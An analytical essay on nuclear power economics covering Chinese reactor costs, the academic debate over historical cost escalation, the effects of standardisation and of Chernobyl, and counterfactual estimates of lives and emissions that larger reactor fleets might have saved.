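The comparison with other countries depends on how yuan are converted to dollars. Nye (2026), in *State-Driven Nuclear Expansion is Winning Energy Race*, a Jamestown Foundation article, puts the cost of the AP1000 at about 20,000 yuan per kilowatt in China and almost $10,800 in Georgia, a fourfold gap at the market exchange rate of about seven yuan to the dollar. Adjusted for purchasing power, the rate is roughly four yuan to the dollar, and the gap shrinks to a little over twofold. That is still large, and the choice of conversion doesn't change the trend within China much.

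The assumed interest rate could affect the cost trend. If an early plant built over six years was actually financed at 8%, removing interest at 3.5% would overstate its overnight cost by about 14% and exaggerate the later decline. Foreign export credits helped finance Daya Bay when interest rates were high, so the decline is probably somewhat exaggerated, but an error of that size is too small to account for a halving of costs.

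Low wages help explain why Chinese reactors are cheap, but not why their costs held steady, since Chinese wages rose several-fold after 2000. Higher productivity or cheaper parts must have made up the difference. Pakistan is another reason to doubt that wages are the main cause. It is the only country to which China has exported power reactors, and its workers earn less than Chinese ones, yet Liu finds that a Hualong One there cost about twice the $2 per watt it costs in China. The comparison is rough, because an export price includes the seller's profit and the expense of moving people and equipment. Still, it suggests that China's low cost depends on its domestic suppliers and institutions, and that exporting the design doesn't reproduce it.

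The data come mostly from state-owned companies, directly or through the press. The companies publicise domestic content because they regard it as an achievement, and nobody independent audits that figure or the costs. Some outside estimates agree with the dataset. Taishan's 85 billion yuan works out at around $3,100 per kilowatt with interest removed in the same way. *Flexible nuclear power and fluctuating renewables?* (2023) lists estimates by the economist Geoffrey Rothwell of $3,200 for Taishan and $3,270 for Sanmen. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because such estimates often draw on the same announcements.

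The greatest difficulty is showing that higher domestic content caused costs to fall. Domestic content rose along with almost everything else that might lower costs, including the size of the industry and the experience of its managers. The plants with unusually low domestic content for their time were the imported AP1000s and EPRs, which were also new, complicated designs, so a line fitted to domestic content alone attributes some of the cost of a new design to low domestic content. Liu accepts that the finding is a correlation and lists wages, scale, financing and hidden subsidies as possible mechanisms, but can't tell them apart with the data.

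Subsidy is the hardest of these to measure. State-owned developers borrow cheaply and sell electricity at stable prices, and Nye describes tax rebates that last up to fifteen years after a reactor opens and account for about 10% of the profits of listed nuclear companies. A central fund takes over the cost of spent fuel in return for a fixed share of each plant's revenue, which spares developers the sort of open-ended liability that caused Britain's attempt to sell its reactors to fail in 1989.

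None of this directly lowers overnight cost, but it greatly affects the price of electricity. Assuming sixty years of operation at 85% of capacity, a plant that costs $2,500 per kilowatt and takes six years to build needs about $15 per megawatt-hour to repay its capital at 3.5%, and about $40 at 9%. Chinese reactors would be fairly cheap even with Western financing, and Chinese financing, under which the state carries the risk, makes them very cheap.

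### Missed targets

China's nuclear programme has been uneven. After the Fukushima accident, the government suspended approvals and reviewed every plant. Approvals resumed in late 2012, but only for new reactors on the coast. Three inland sites in Hunan, Hubei and Jiangxi, where companies had begun preparing the ground, remain unbuilt because officials worried about drought and contaminating the Yangtze. From 2016 to 2018, the government approved no conventional reactors while it waited for the first AP1000s and EPRs to work.

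A reactor takes about six years to go from approval to operation, so a pause in approvals in 2017 means fewer new reactors on the grid in 2023. China has missed its last three five-year targets, though by less each time.

| End of year | Target (GW) | Built (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 40 | about 27 |
| 2020 | 58 | about 50 |
| 2025 | 70 | 62.5 |

Local protests in China stopped two fuel-industry projects, a uranium-processing plant at Jiangmen in 2013 and a reprocessing plant planned for Lianyungang in 2016. Nye attributes the absence of large protests since then to tighter social control and notes that citizens have few ways to challenge a project in court. A democracy could not copy rules kept stable this way, although South Korea built most of its fleet after becoming one.

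China's government has approved about ten reactors a year since 2022. On 31 July 2026 it approved six Hualong Ones, at Jinqimen, Taipingling and Zhuanghe, and two Guohe Ones at a new site, Laiyang (World Nuclear News, *China approves construction of eight more reactors*, 2026). Four of the Hualong Ones will demonstrate an updated version, Hualong One 2.0. *China Approves Eight New Nuclear Reactors Worth USD24 Billion* (Lin, 2026) counts 49 approvals since 2022 and puts each new reactor at about 20 billion yuan ($3 billion). That is a budgeted cost, and Taishan went far over its budget.

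The industry hopes to build the new version in 54 months or less, according to Yicai Global's *China Takes Steps to Speed Up Third-Generation Nuclear Power Rollout* (2026). The same article shows that China's standardisation is incomplete, because the country's two largest nuclear companies long used different technical standards that regulators are still trying to align. The companies are bringing in private investors, whose share in the San'ao plant rises from 2% in its first phase to 30% in its third.

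China's nuclear capacity overtook France's this summer and is now 65 gigawatts, according to IntelliNews' *China expands nuclear build as capacity overtakes France* (2026). China's target for 2030 is 110 gigawatts, but it would have only about 106 even if all 38 reactors under construction opened by then. Francois Morin, the World Nuclear Association's China director, told the Taipei Times (2026) that the country will probably reach 110 a few years late, unless officials count plants that are still being built.

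### Five per cent of the electricity

China has the world's largest nuclear construction programme, but nuclear power supplies only about 5% of its electricity. That share is no higher than in 2021 because demand has grown as fast as nuclear output. In 2025 fossil fuels supplied 58% and renewables 37%, according to REN21's *2026 China Case Study* (2026). Nuclear power's share is much higher in a few coastal provinces. In Fujian and Liaoning it is over a fifth, about the same as in the United States.

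China added about 2.5 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2025 and an estimated 275 gigawatts of solar in the first eleven months of that year, according to RenewEconomy. Solar panels in China produce roughly 13% of their maximum output over a year and reactors nearly 90%, so the new panels will generate about sixteen times as much electricity as the new reactors. By June 2026 China had 1.95 terawatts of wind and solar, thirty times its nuclear capacity, according to Enerdata's *China sets 17% CO2 emissions intensity reduction target* (2026).

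Wind and solar also strain the grid because their output varies, and planners want reactors partly to supply power at night and in calm weather. Liu estimates that Chinese reactors now cost $1.80 to $2.50 per watt and have to cost about $2 to compete with Chinese renewables and storage. China has avoided the cost escalation that hurt other nuclear programmes, but the costs of solar panels and batteries are still falling.

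## Why countries diverged: the cost data and the statistical tests

Reactor costs rose steeply in the United States, less steeply in France, and hardly at all in China after the early 2000s. One country's history can't show which of its many peculiarities explains its costs, so researchers have pooled data from many countries and tested the explanations statistically. Their answers seem to conflict on whether costs tend to rise with experience and whether accidents mattered much.

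### Do nuclear costs always rise?

Around 2010, many energy researchers thought nuclear power became more expensive wherever countries built a lot of it, but nearly all their evidence came from the United States and France in the 1970s and 1980s. For a 2016 paper, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in the United States, France, Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea, 58% of the world's reactors. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, their Breakthrough Institute summary of the paper, concludes that there is "no inherent cost escalation trend associated with nuclear technology".

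The claim rests on how much costs differed between countries. Pielke, who uses the same data in 2010 dollars, finds that American costs rose from roughly $1,000 to nearly $11,000 per kilowatt. Most Japanese reactors begun in the 1970s cost $1,300–2,400 per kilowatt, and those begun between the 1980s and 2004 cost $2,200–5,700, so costs there also rose but then levelled off within a wide band. South Korea's costs fell from about $3,500 for the first reactor to $1,690 for a pair begun in 1997, then rose to between $1,760 and $2,060 for the larger APR1400s. Costs also varied widely within the United States. St. Lucie 2 in Florida, one of the last plants of its generation to start construction, took six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt.

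Two groups of critics replied in the same journal. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) defended their own work in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, because Koomey and Hultman had published the American costs and Grubler the French ones. Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues, most of them at the University of Sussex, wrote the other reply, *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*.

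Both groups objected that overnight cost leaves out interest, which on Lovering's own figures made up 46% of the upfront cost of an average American reactor. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) replied in *Apples and oranges* that interest depends on each country's economy and financing, which vary so much that including it would hide any trend in construction costs.

The two sides are answering different questions. If overnight cost stays at $3,000 per kilowatt while construction time rises from five years to ten, then at an 8% cost of capital the plant's cost on opening day rises from about $3,660 to $4,520 per kilowatt. None of that increase appears in overnight cost, which excludes interest. If every plant instead takes seven years and the cost of capital falls from 10% to 4%, the opening-day cost drops by 19%, although the builders have not improved. Customers pay the opening-day cost,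 so the critics are right that overnight costs understate what nuclear power came to cost. But overnight cost is the better measure of whether builders improved with practice.

Cost overruns are similarly confused with rising costs. In Gilbert and colleagues' sample of 180 reactors, built in seven countries between 1969 and 2005, more than 97% went over budget. The median overrun was 65% and the average was 117%, compared with averages of 71% for hydroelectric dams, 13% for coal, gas and similar plants, 8% for wind farms and 1% for solar. But an overrun measures how far the final cost exceeded the forecast. A utility that forecasts $2,000 per kilowatt for every plant and pays $3,300 each time has a 65% overrun on each plant but no upward trend in cost. Overruns matter greatly to lenders and help explain why private investors avoid reactors, but they don't refute Lovering's claim.

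The objections to the data are harder to answer. Lovering took French costs from the state auditors, who according to Koomey and colleagues left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and pre-opening expenses, putting the fleet's cost at €73 billion instead of €83 billion. The missing money was probably spread unevenly across the fleet, which would change the trend in French costs. For their working paper *Nuclear reactors' construction costs*, Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel (2013) obtained the engineering costs from EDF and added them back. This raises the cost of Chooz by 35%, to €2,200 per kilowatt, but the cost of the whole fleet by 14%. On their figures, French costs rose about 2.4 times between 1980 and 2000, much more than the audit suggests but less than Grubler's first estimate.

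The sample also includes very small early plants. Japan's first, a 10-megawatt demonstration reactor, cost about $12,400 per kilowatt, so any cost series that starts there will seem to fall. Koomey and colleagues rightly think such plants are of little use for judging the cost of a 1,000-megawatt reactor. They also object to including the American turnkey plants, but those could bias the result the other way. If the data record what utilities paid rather than what vendors spent, the series starts too low and exaggerates the later rise.

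South Korea is the only country in the sample where the critics see costs falling in the modern era, and the utility's figures are unaudited. Gilbert and colleagues found that the paper gives the number of Korean reactors as 24, 25, 26 and 28 in different places. Since 24 were running in 2014, they suspect that some of the costs were estimates for unfinished plants. They also note that recent Korean reactors, at about $2,000 per kilowatt, cost as much as the more expensive reactors built elsewhere in the 1970s, so South Korea may have started with high costs and then caught up with other countries.

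Later studies mostly support the critics on the general direction of costs. In *An analysis of the historical trends in nuclear power plant construction costs*, Matsuo and Nei (2019) used Japanese utilities' official filings to show that unit costs had risen. Cunha, Szklo and colleagues compared light-water reactors from 1955 to 2016 and found that newer ones cost 60% more on average, and that the point at which experience stopped lowering costs differed between countries. But the Chinese data that Liu and colleagues published in 2025 show a second case in which costs fell and then stabilized, and this one does not rely on the Korean utility's data. Costs have usually risen since the 1970s, but the increases are very unlikely to be inherent in the technology.

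### Standard designs and building time

If costs don't have to rise, something must have kept them down in some places. In the published version of *Nuclear reactors' construction costs*, Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel (2015) used 128 French and American observations to test whether standardisation was the reason. The numbers below come from the working paper.

Delay raises a plant's cost, but a utility can also spend extra to finish sooner, so a simple comparison of building time and cost mixes up the two effects. To separate them, the researchers used expected growth in electricity demand, which gives a utility a reason to build faster but doesn't directly change the cost of construction. Any difference in cost between plants begun under high and low demand forecasts should then come from the difference in speed.

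By this method, a plant that takes 10% longer to build has an overnight cost about 20% higher, or 11% higher in a version that also accounts for innovation, so the estimate depends heavily on what the model includes. American demand forecasts also fell in the 1970s just as safety rules multiplied, so the method may attribute some of the cost of those rules to slow building.

Experience lowered construction costs only when the same *architect-engineer* (the firm that designs the plant and coordinates its construction) built the same model again. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel put the saving on the second unit at 12.4%, but this is probably a little high, because their elasticity of −0.124 implies that doubling experience saves about 8%. Experience with other models did not lower costs and was associated with longer construction times. Plants also cost roughly a quarter less when the utility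 acted as its own architect-engineer, as EDF did.

They measured how mixed a country's construction programme was by squaring each model's share of the reactors under construction and adding up the squares. The result is 1 for a single model and 0.2 for five models in equal numbers. They then extended the analysis of building time, but not cost, to six countries.

| Country | Reactors | Average years to build | Average design index |
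|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 50 | 4.1 | 0.34 |
| South Korea | 23 | 4.9 | 0.67 |
| France | 58 | 6.5 | 0.47 |
| Canada | 22 | 7.1 | 0.36 |
| United Kingdom | 17 | 8.6 | 0.86 |
| United States | 98 | 9.3 | 0.15 |

French plants took 30% less time to build than American ones. The difference in the design index would account for 9 to 17 percentage points of that, depending on the estimate used. Standardisation therefore explains a large share for a single cause, but much of the gap has other causes.

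Japan and Britain fit the pattern badly. Japan built fastest despite a fairly mixed programme. Britain has the highest index but built nearly as slowly as the United States. Its index looks wrong, however, because Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel define a model by its cooling system and containment. That seems to put Britain's gas-cooled reactors into one group, even though consortia built them to several designs. The index therefore doesn't capture the kind of variety that caused trouble at Dungeness B.

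Their estimate of how reactor size affects cost is also uncertain. They found that a reactor 10% larger costs about 5% less per kilowatt, but Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, using only French plants, found that larger reactors cost more.

Accidents slowed construction in some analyses. In the two-country analysis, American plants affected by Three Mile Island took about 31% longer to build, French plants took no longer, and Chernobyl added about 6% to construction times in both countries. In the six-country analysis, Chernobyl added about 20%. *The effect of economic growth, oil prices, and the benefits of reactor standardization* (Csereklyei, Thurner and colleagues, 2016) detected no delay from accidents, according to Brutschin and colleagues. It did find that builders finished sooner in richer countries, in countries whose economies were about to grow faster, and when oil prices were high.

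### Which countries built a first reactor

Cost data only cover countries that built reactors. Brutschin and colleagues asked why some countries never did. They took 79 countries that had stated an interest in nuclear power and had a grid of more than 1 gigawatt, and recorded whether and when each connected its first sizeable reactor between 1950 and 2018. They excluded small early prototypes if no other reactor followed soon. For Pakistan, they counted a 300-megawatt reactor from 2000 rather than a 90-megawatt one from 1972.

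They then estimated how different conditions changed the odds that a country would connect its first reactor in a given year.

| Condition | Odds of a first reactor |
|---|---|
| Electricity use growing by more than 2 terawatt-hours a year | Over ten times higher |
| More than a quarter of power-station fuel imported | Three times higher |
| A much larger economy (one standard deviation) | Twice as high |
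| Foreign policy close to that of the United States | Perhaps 50% higher |
| A more liberalised electricity market | 50% lower |

Multiplying the odds by ten would raise a country's 1% chance in a given year to about 9%. The threshold for demand growth makes practical sense. A 1-gigawatt reactor produces about 7.4 terawatt-hours a year, so a country whose electricity use grows by 2 terawatt-hours a year could absorb a new reactor about every four years. But the threshold is an absolute amount, so it partly measures the size of the economy. A large economy can pass it when electricity use grows by 1%, while a small one can fall short even with 10% growth.

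Supplier countries also mattered. Members of the OECD and of Comecon, the Soviet-led economic bloc, had more than four times the odds of other countries. Four suppliers (the United States, the Soviet Union, Canada and Germany) provided the first reactor in most of the countries that bought one. The pursuit of nuclear weapons seemed to raise the odds fivefold, but the effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for the size of the economy, probably because large countries tend to want both weapons and reactors.

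This suggests that the spread of nuclear power stopped because few suitable countries were left. By the 1980s nearly every OECD and Comecon country with fast-growing demand already had reactors. The exceptions were Australia and Norway, which export fuel, and Turkey, which was politically unstable. Between 1990 and 2010 only China, Pakistan and Romania connected a first reactor to the grid that met the study's criteria.

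In *Destined for decline?* (2020), Markard, Bento and colleagues instead saw nuclear power losing its suppliers, its legitimacy and its place in competitive electricity markets, with a future mainly in state-controlled niches such as Russia and China. Brutschin and colleagues also find that liberalised markets discourage reactors, but the two papers differ on whether nuclear power can spread again. Bangladesh, which had growing demand and a willing supplier in Russia, began building its first reactor in 2017, which supports Brutschin's view that it can.

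Brutschin and colleagues conclude that accidents played only a minor role, but their test of this is weak. They count an accident as a possible influence only in the year it happened and the two years after. A country that gave up its plans because of Chernobyl would otherwise have opened its reactor in the 1990s, too late for the test to link the cancellation to the accident. They partly address this by repeating the analysis with the start of construction, but that also comes years after the decision to build. The study also has at most 34 first reactors to explain, which is few for so many possible causes.

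Nor does it cover what happened after the first reactor. France and Italy both count as countries that succeeded.

### Did Chernobyl stop the building?

In the preliminary draft *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) treat the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 as a natural experiment. They argue that fossil fuel interests turned the resulting public fear into policy.

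They took 34 countries that have built or are building reactors and compared the yearly change in the number of operating reactors before and after the accident. In the 15 that were democracies in 1985, growth fell by 0.7 reactors per country per year, or by 1.0–1.2 after adjusting for long-run trends or income. In the other 19, growth did not fall in the simple comparison but fell by about 0.3 after the adjustments.

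The researchers then looked for the political mechanism in two countries. In the United States, fossil fuel companies increased their campaign donations relative to other firms by about 40% in the 1986 election cycle and by about 49% over the following decade. Before Chernobyl, members of Congress cast fewer anti-nuclear votes when they received more fossil fuel money, but after the accident they cast more anti-nuclear votes when they received more of it, mainly on closely divided bills.

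Newspaper coverage showed a similar pattern. Fossil fuel companies did not buy more advertising after the accident, but papers that had relied more on their advertising beforehand printed more anti-nuclear articles. By the draft's estimate, papers that had been twice as dependent on it printed about 20% more of these articles.

In Britain, mining unions openly sponsored some Labour MPs. After Chernobyl, these MPs each gave an extra 0.13 anti-nuclear speeches a month, while the average for all MPs was 0.02. MPs sponsored by other unions did not change how often they gave such speeches. The mining unions' MPs also did not start talking more about health or clean air, which makes it less likely that concern for safety explains their speeches.

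This is decent evidence that coal and oil interests saw an opportunity, but much weaker evidence that they stopped reactors. Parliament hardly ever voted on nuclear power, as the researchers acknowledge, and the miners' allies were in opposition to a government that wanted reactors partly to weaken the miners. Britain's plans for more reactors collapsed in 1989, when ministers tried to sell the industry to investors.

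The more serious objection is that American utilities placed their last orders for nuclear plants in 1978, eight years before Chernobyl. Every plant they finished from that generation was on order by 1973. According to Koomey and colleagues, 40% of American cancellations came before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The Breakthrough Institute reports that no American plant began construction between that accident and 2009. These dates contradict Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), a blog post by the economist Alex Tabarrok, which takes the draft to show that Chernobyl ended nuclear construction in the United States.

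Counting operating reactors hides when utilities stopped ordering them. Suppose a country orders reactors steadily until 1973, then stops, and each takes eight to fifteen years to open. Its count keeps rising through the early 1980s and levels off by 1988, with or without the Chernobyl accident in 1986. The draft treats the growth before 1986 as if it would have continued without the accident, but that growth came from orders utilities had stopped placing a decade earlier. The same delay is why Three Mile Island seems to have had no effect in the draft's graphs.

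Much the same happened elsewhere. West Germany started building its last reactors in 1982. France had already cut its orders because it had too much electricity, and Italy had barely built anything for twenty years. But Japan, a democracy, connected 15 reactors to the grid in the 1990s. The draft also classifies South Korea by its political system in 1985, so it counts as undemocratic even though it built most of its fleet as a democracy.

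Oil prices also collapsed in 1986, the year of the accident, and Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel list this among the popular explanations for the end of American reactor building. Cheap oil made reactors less attractive and hurt the companies whose donations the draft studies, so either change could have had an economic cause.

Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016) calls the accident just one factor, which seems about right. The accident may well have prevented a recovery, and it changed votes and party policy in Italy and West Germany. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), an earlier version of the research, attributed the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies. That explanation fits the evidence on building times better than a sudden halt does. A convincing test would use orders or construction starts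 as the outcome.

### The 318 million life-years

Makarin and colleagues also estimate that the slowdown caused the loss of 318 million life-years. This figure is better known than the rest of the paper, and it comes from a short calculation.

1. The simplest comparison gives 0.301 fewer new reactors per country per year. Multiplying by 34 countries and 38 years gives 389 missing reactors.
2. Satellite measurements from 2001 to 2020 show how hazy the air was in the city nearest each nuclear plant. Haze fell by about a fifth after a plant opened, in the estimate that excludes China.
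3. Published conversion factors turn less haze into less fine-particle pollution, and less pollution into longer lives. The result is about 816,000 life-years per plant.
4. Multiplying the two numbers gives roughly 318 million.

The timing problem also affects the first step. The US estimate extends the trend from before Chernobyl and gives 173 missing reactors and 141 million lost life-years. The country would have had to keep opening four or five reactors a year until 2024, ending with about 267. At today's output per reactor, these would supply half of its electricity. France reached a higher share, but only by finding uses for a large surplus.

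The steps also seem mismatched, because the 389 is a number of reactors but the pollution estimate is for a plant, which the researchers treat as open once its first reactor runs. Many plants have two or more reactors. If the average is two, the total is about twice what it should be.

In the other direction, the researchers used the lowest of their three estimates of missing reactors, and the others would give about 790 and 880. They warn that the figure "should not be interpreted literally", partly because the pollution data start fifteen years after the accident, and they leave out the cost of any meltdowns at the extra reactors. The direction of the effect is almost certainly right, since coal smoke kills people and reactors replace coal. But its size depends mostly on the estimate of 389 missing reactors, and nothing in the American record supports attributing a number like that to Chernobyl.

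### Different outcomes, and the national cases compared

Studies treat Italy differently depending on the outcome they measure. Brutschin and colleagues count it as a success because it opened a reactor early. Makarin and colleagues count it as a democracy that lost reactors after Chernobyl. Lovering and colleagues leave out Italy and Britain because they studied costs in countries with long building records. Each choice is reasonable, but the three studies don't give a common answer to why nuclear power failed in Italy.

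Much of the disagreement about accidents comes from combining different outcomes. Accidents could have made unfinished plants slower and more expensive to build but had little effect on which countries built a first reactor, because most suitable countries already had one by 1986. The remaining dispute is about new orders in countries that already had reactors. The evidence there favours demand and cost over accidents as the explanation, because both turned unfavourable before the accidents in most countries.

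The table below sets the eight national cases against the six explanations. Six causes that can each be present or absent allow 64 combinations, so eight countries are too few to show how much each cause mattered, but they can rule out some simple answers. Every country that kept building for decades had secure financing, backed by the state or by captive customers, but so did Italy and Britain, whose programmes went badly. Repeated designs helped France, South Korea and China, yet Japan built faster than any of them with a more mixed fleet. Demand growth slowed before orders ended in the United States, France and West Germany, with a delay of about ten years in France, where the state kept paying. Japan was the only country where an accident stopped a programme that was still expanding.

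A dash marks a cause for which the evidence is thin.

| Country and outcome | Regulation | Financing | Electricity demand | Designs | Accidents and protest | State capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: last orders in 1978 | Rules changed during construction | Utilities bore overruns, and states later refused to pass on some costs | Growth fell from 7% to 3% a year | Many designs, about fifty owners | Three Mile Island raised costs after orders had collapsed | Federal support, but dispersed decisions |
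| France: 58 reactors by 1999 | Stable, with no independent regulator until 2006 | State utility with cheap loans | Far below forecast, which ended orders about ten years later | Long series of one design, then costlier new ones | Protest faded by the late 1970s | Strong: one utility, one vendor |
| Italy: four plants, closed by 1990 | — | State utility | — | Three types in the first three plants | Chernobyl led to a vote that ended a stalled programme | Weak: could not impose sites |
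| West Germany: last plants opened by 1989, closed by 2023 | Courts could block each partial permit | — | Flat in the 1990s | A repeated design only at the end | Protest produced a party that won a phase-out law | Policy reversed several times |
| Japan: grew until 2011, then halted | Lax before Fukushima, strict after | Prices guaranteed a return | Rose until 2010 | Fairly mixed | Fukushima stopped the whole fleet | Strong: grants to host towns |
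| Britain: no new plant begun between Sizewell B and Hinkley Point C | Many design changes at Hinkley Point C | Cheap until 1989, then left to investors | — | Several versions of each gas-cooled type | Little effect | Plans and financing changed repeatedly |
| South Korea: still building | Stable rules, but forged certificates | State utility with cheap credit | Grew quickly | One standard design, then a larger version | Fukushima and the forgeries preceded a five-year pause in new projects | Strong, though policy changed with each president |
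| China: largest programme under way | Stable during construction | State companies with cheap loans | Grew as fast as nuclear output | A few repeated designs | Fukushima paused approvals and blocked inland sites | Strong: central approval and state developers |

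## Estimates of what continued building would have changed

People who say that a country lost lives, money or a cleaner climate by giving up nuclear power may mean that it closed working plants or that it never built a much larger fleet. Closing a working plant removes a known amount of electricity, and grid records show what replaced it. For a fleet that was never built, researchers have to assume what each reactor would have cost, how many utilities would have ordered one and how much electricity people would have used. The 318 million lost life-years that Makarin and colleagues link to Chernobyl depend on assumptions about an unbuilt fleet.

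### A thousand American reactors

The most familiar hypothetical fleet is the 1,000 reactors that President Richard Nixon supposedly planned for the year 2000 under Project Independence, his response to the Arab oil embargo. An article in The Washington Times (2024) describes a "proposal to construct 1,000 nuclear reactors" and says that they would now meet 200% of American energy needs.

Nixon announced the project in a speech archived by CVCE as *Address given by Richard Nixon (7 November 1973)*. He promised that by 1980 the country would be able to meet its energy needs from its own resources, and he asked the AEC to cut the time needed to bring a nuclear plant into service from ten years to six. He gave no number of reactors, either then or when he restated the goal on 25 November in the *Address to the Nation About National Energy Policy* (1973). The closest he came to a target was a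 forecast in his *Special Message to the Congress on Energy Policy* (1973), sent in April before the embargo, that nuclear power would supply more than a quarter of American electricity by 1985 and over half by 2000.

The figure of 1,000 probably comes from the AEC. According to a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the lowest case in the AEC's 1974 forecast was 850 gigawatts by 2000. Reactors of that period produced about a gigawatt each. A year later the AEC's successor in energy research cut the lowest case to 625 gigawatts. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences cites another official forecast of 1,200 gigawatts and gives the actual capacity in 2000 as 98.

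The weakest assumption was growth in electricity demand. *Consensus Forecast of U.S. Energy Supply and Demand to the Year 2000* (Lane, 1977) explains that most forecasters extended past growth in electricity use, converted the result into power stations, subtracted the existing ones and gave nuclear power a share of the rest. At the old growth rate of 7% a year, Americans would have used 6.2 times as much electricity in 2000 as in 1973. They used roughly twice as much, and that difference alone removes about two-thirds of the forecast reactors. Planners in both America and France were slow to adjust. Global Chance, a French group critical of nuclear power, shows that even in 1979 French planners expected the country to use 530–700 terawatt-hours in 2000, compared with the 430 it actually used.

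The 97 gigawatts of reactors in the United States now supply 17.7% of its electricity, so 1,000 gigawatts would supply about 1.8 times as much as the country uses. The 200% figure is roughly right for electricity but not for total energy, which includes fuel burned in cars, factories and boilers. Utilities would have had no reason to pay for such a surplus.

A 1979 report from GAO, the congressional audit office, contains a more defensible alternative because it does not depend on a guess about new orders. If the government had issued no more construction permits and utilities had finished every plant that already had one, capacity would have peaked at 152 gigawatts, more than 50 percent above current US capacity. This assumes that utilities would have finished plants that many of them cancelled.

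### Extending the early learning rates

The most ambitious estimate, in Lang's *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates; Disruption and Global Benefits Forgone* (2017), covers the whole world. Lang plots the overnight costs that Lovering and colleagues collected for seven countries against the total capacity on which construction had begun worldwide. Costs fell at first and then rose. For the United States, Lang puts the turning point at 1967, when the world total reached 32 gigawatts. American costs fell 23% with each doubling of world capacity before then and rose 94% with each doubling afterwards.

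Lang's counterfactual assumes that the learning rates from before the turning point continued until 2015. Even if the world had built no more reactors than it did, an American reactor would then have cost $349 per kilowatt and a French one $257, or roughly 5–15% of the actual cost.

Lang also estimates that if the world had gone on adding 30 gigawatts a year after 1985, as it did in the middle of that decade, reactors could have replaced 69,000 terawatt-hours of coal power by 2015 and prevented about 4.2 million deaths. If building had kept accelerating as it did from 1960 to 1976, reactors could have replaced 186,000 terawatt-hours of coal and gas power, preventing 9.5 million deaths and 174 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. These results depend on the number of reactors and not directly on their cost, but the cost curve makes such a large number believable.

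The early learning rate is the weakest part of Lang's estimate. Lang uses data from Lovering and colleagues that include very small early reactors and turnkey prices, both of which probably make costs seem to fall faster before 1967 than they did. Experience also can't explain much of the early fall, because utilities had hardly any full-scale plants to learn from.

Lang replies that no physical or technical obstacle prevented the early rates from continuing, and that South Korea has had a learning rate of 33% since 1972. But Lang measures that rate against world capacity, which has doubled less than twice since then. South Korea's own capacity doubled about five times while its costs roughly halved, so its rate is nearer 13%. Its cheapest reactors cost $1,690 per kilowatt in the same 2010 dollars, almost five times what Lang projects for America.

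Another problem with the accelerating case is that, by Lang's formula, builders would have started work on about 106 gigawatts in 2015 alone, whereas the most that has ever entered service in one year is 40 gigawatts, in 1985. Lang points out that the projected capacity for 2000, 1,152 gigawatts, falls within the range of 913 to 1,722 that an international energy workshop published in the 1970s. That is weak support, because forecasters then were extending the same rapid growth.

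Lang also holds electricity demand at its actual level even though reactors become far cheaper. Lang considers this conservative, because cheap power would have reached people who still burn wood and dung indoors. But the assumption could also overstate the benefit. If cheap electricity had raised demand, some of the extra reactors would have served new uses and left coal plants running. Lang accepts that replacing all coal power was unlikely.

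### How much the learning rate matters

Small differences in the learning rate compound into large differences in cost. Growing from 100 to 1,000 gigawatts takes 3.3 doublings. If cost falls 10% with each doubling, the last reactor costs about 70% as much as the first (0.9^3.3). If cost rises 10% with each doubling, the last reactor costs 137% as much (1.1^3.3). The table also includes Lang's two American rates.

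| Change in cost with each doubling | Cost at 1,000 GW, if cost at 100 GW is 100 |
|---|---|
| Falls 23% (Lang, United States before 1967) | 42 |
| Falls 10% | 70 |
| No change | 100 |
| Rises 10% | 137 |
| Rises 94% (Lang, United States after 1967) | about 900 |

At the two moderate rates, a 1-gigawatt plant that costs $6 billion at the start would cost $4.2 billion or $8.2 billion at the end. The historical record doesn't show which rate a larger American fleet would have followed. France's costs rose moderately and China's stayed about level after their early fall, so anything from a slight fall to a moderate rise seems plausible.

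The learning rate also affects how many reactors utilities order. Orders may well continue to 1,000 gigawatts if costs fall, but if costs rise, utilities stop long before that, and most of the larger fleet's estimated savings in lives and emissions drop out of the calculation.

### What existing reactors prevented

Estimates based on reactors that actually ran don't need a learning rate. The best known comes from *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (2013), by the climate scientists Kharecha and Hansen. They calculated that if fossil fuels had produced the electricity that the world's reactors generated between 1971 and 2009, air pollution would have caused 1.84 million more deaths and carbon dioxide emissions would have been 64 billion tonnes higher.

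The weakest assumption is the number of deaths per unit of fossil electricity, which Kharecha and Hansen named as their largest source of uncertainty. Their upper estimate is over 7.5 million deaths, according to World Nuclear News' *Life-saving case for nuclear*, partly because some coal plants emit three times as much dangerous pollution as the average they used. Their central figure is fairly cautious because it relies on death rates for Europe, where coal plants are cleaner than in much of the world. That figure works out at roughly 29 deaths per terawatt-hour, while Lang uses 60 for coal. At 29, Lang's 4.2 million deaths would become two million. Lang's source has also revised its world average for coal, from 161 in 2008 to 60 in 2012.

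It is also uncertain what would have replaced the reactors. Sovacool and colleagues objected that the calculation treats nuclear power as the only major alternative to fossil fuels. Kharecha and Hansen denied this in *Response to comment on "Prevented mortality and greenhouse gas emissions"*, but for most of the period coal, oil and gas were the realistic substitutes in most countries. A better reason for caution is that some of the electricity would never have been generated without the reactors. EDF promoted electric heating to use up its surplus, and many French homes would otherwise have burned oil or gas, causing a different amount of pollution than fossil-fuel power plants would have.

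### Germany's closed reactors

The German closures of 2011 allow a closer test, because they happened within days and hourly data show how other power plants responded. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) used machine learning on hourly records to estimate how the remaining plants would have run if the closed reactors had stayed available, then compared that estimate with what happened. Coal plants and net imports replaced most of the lost output.

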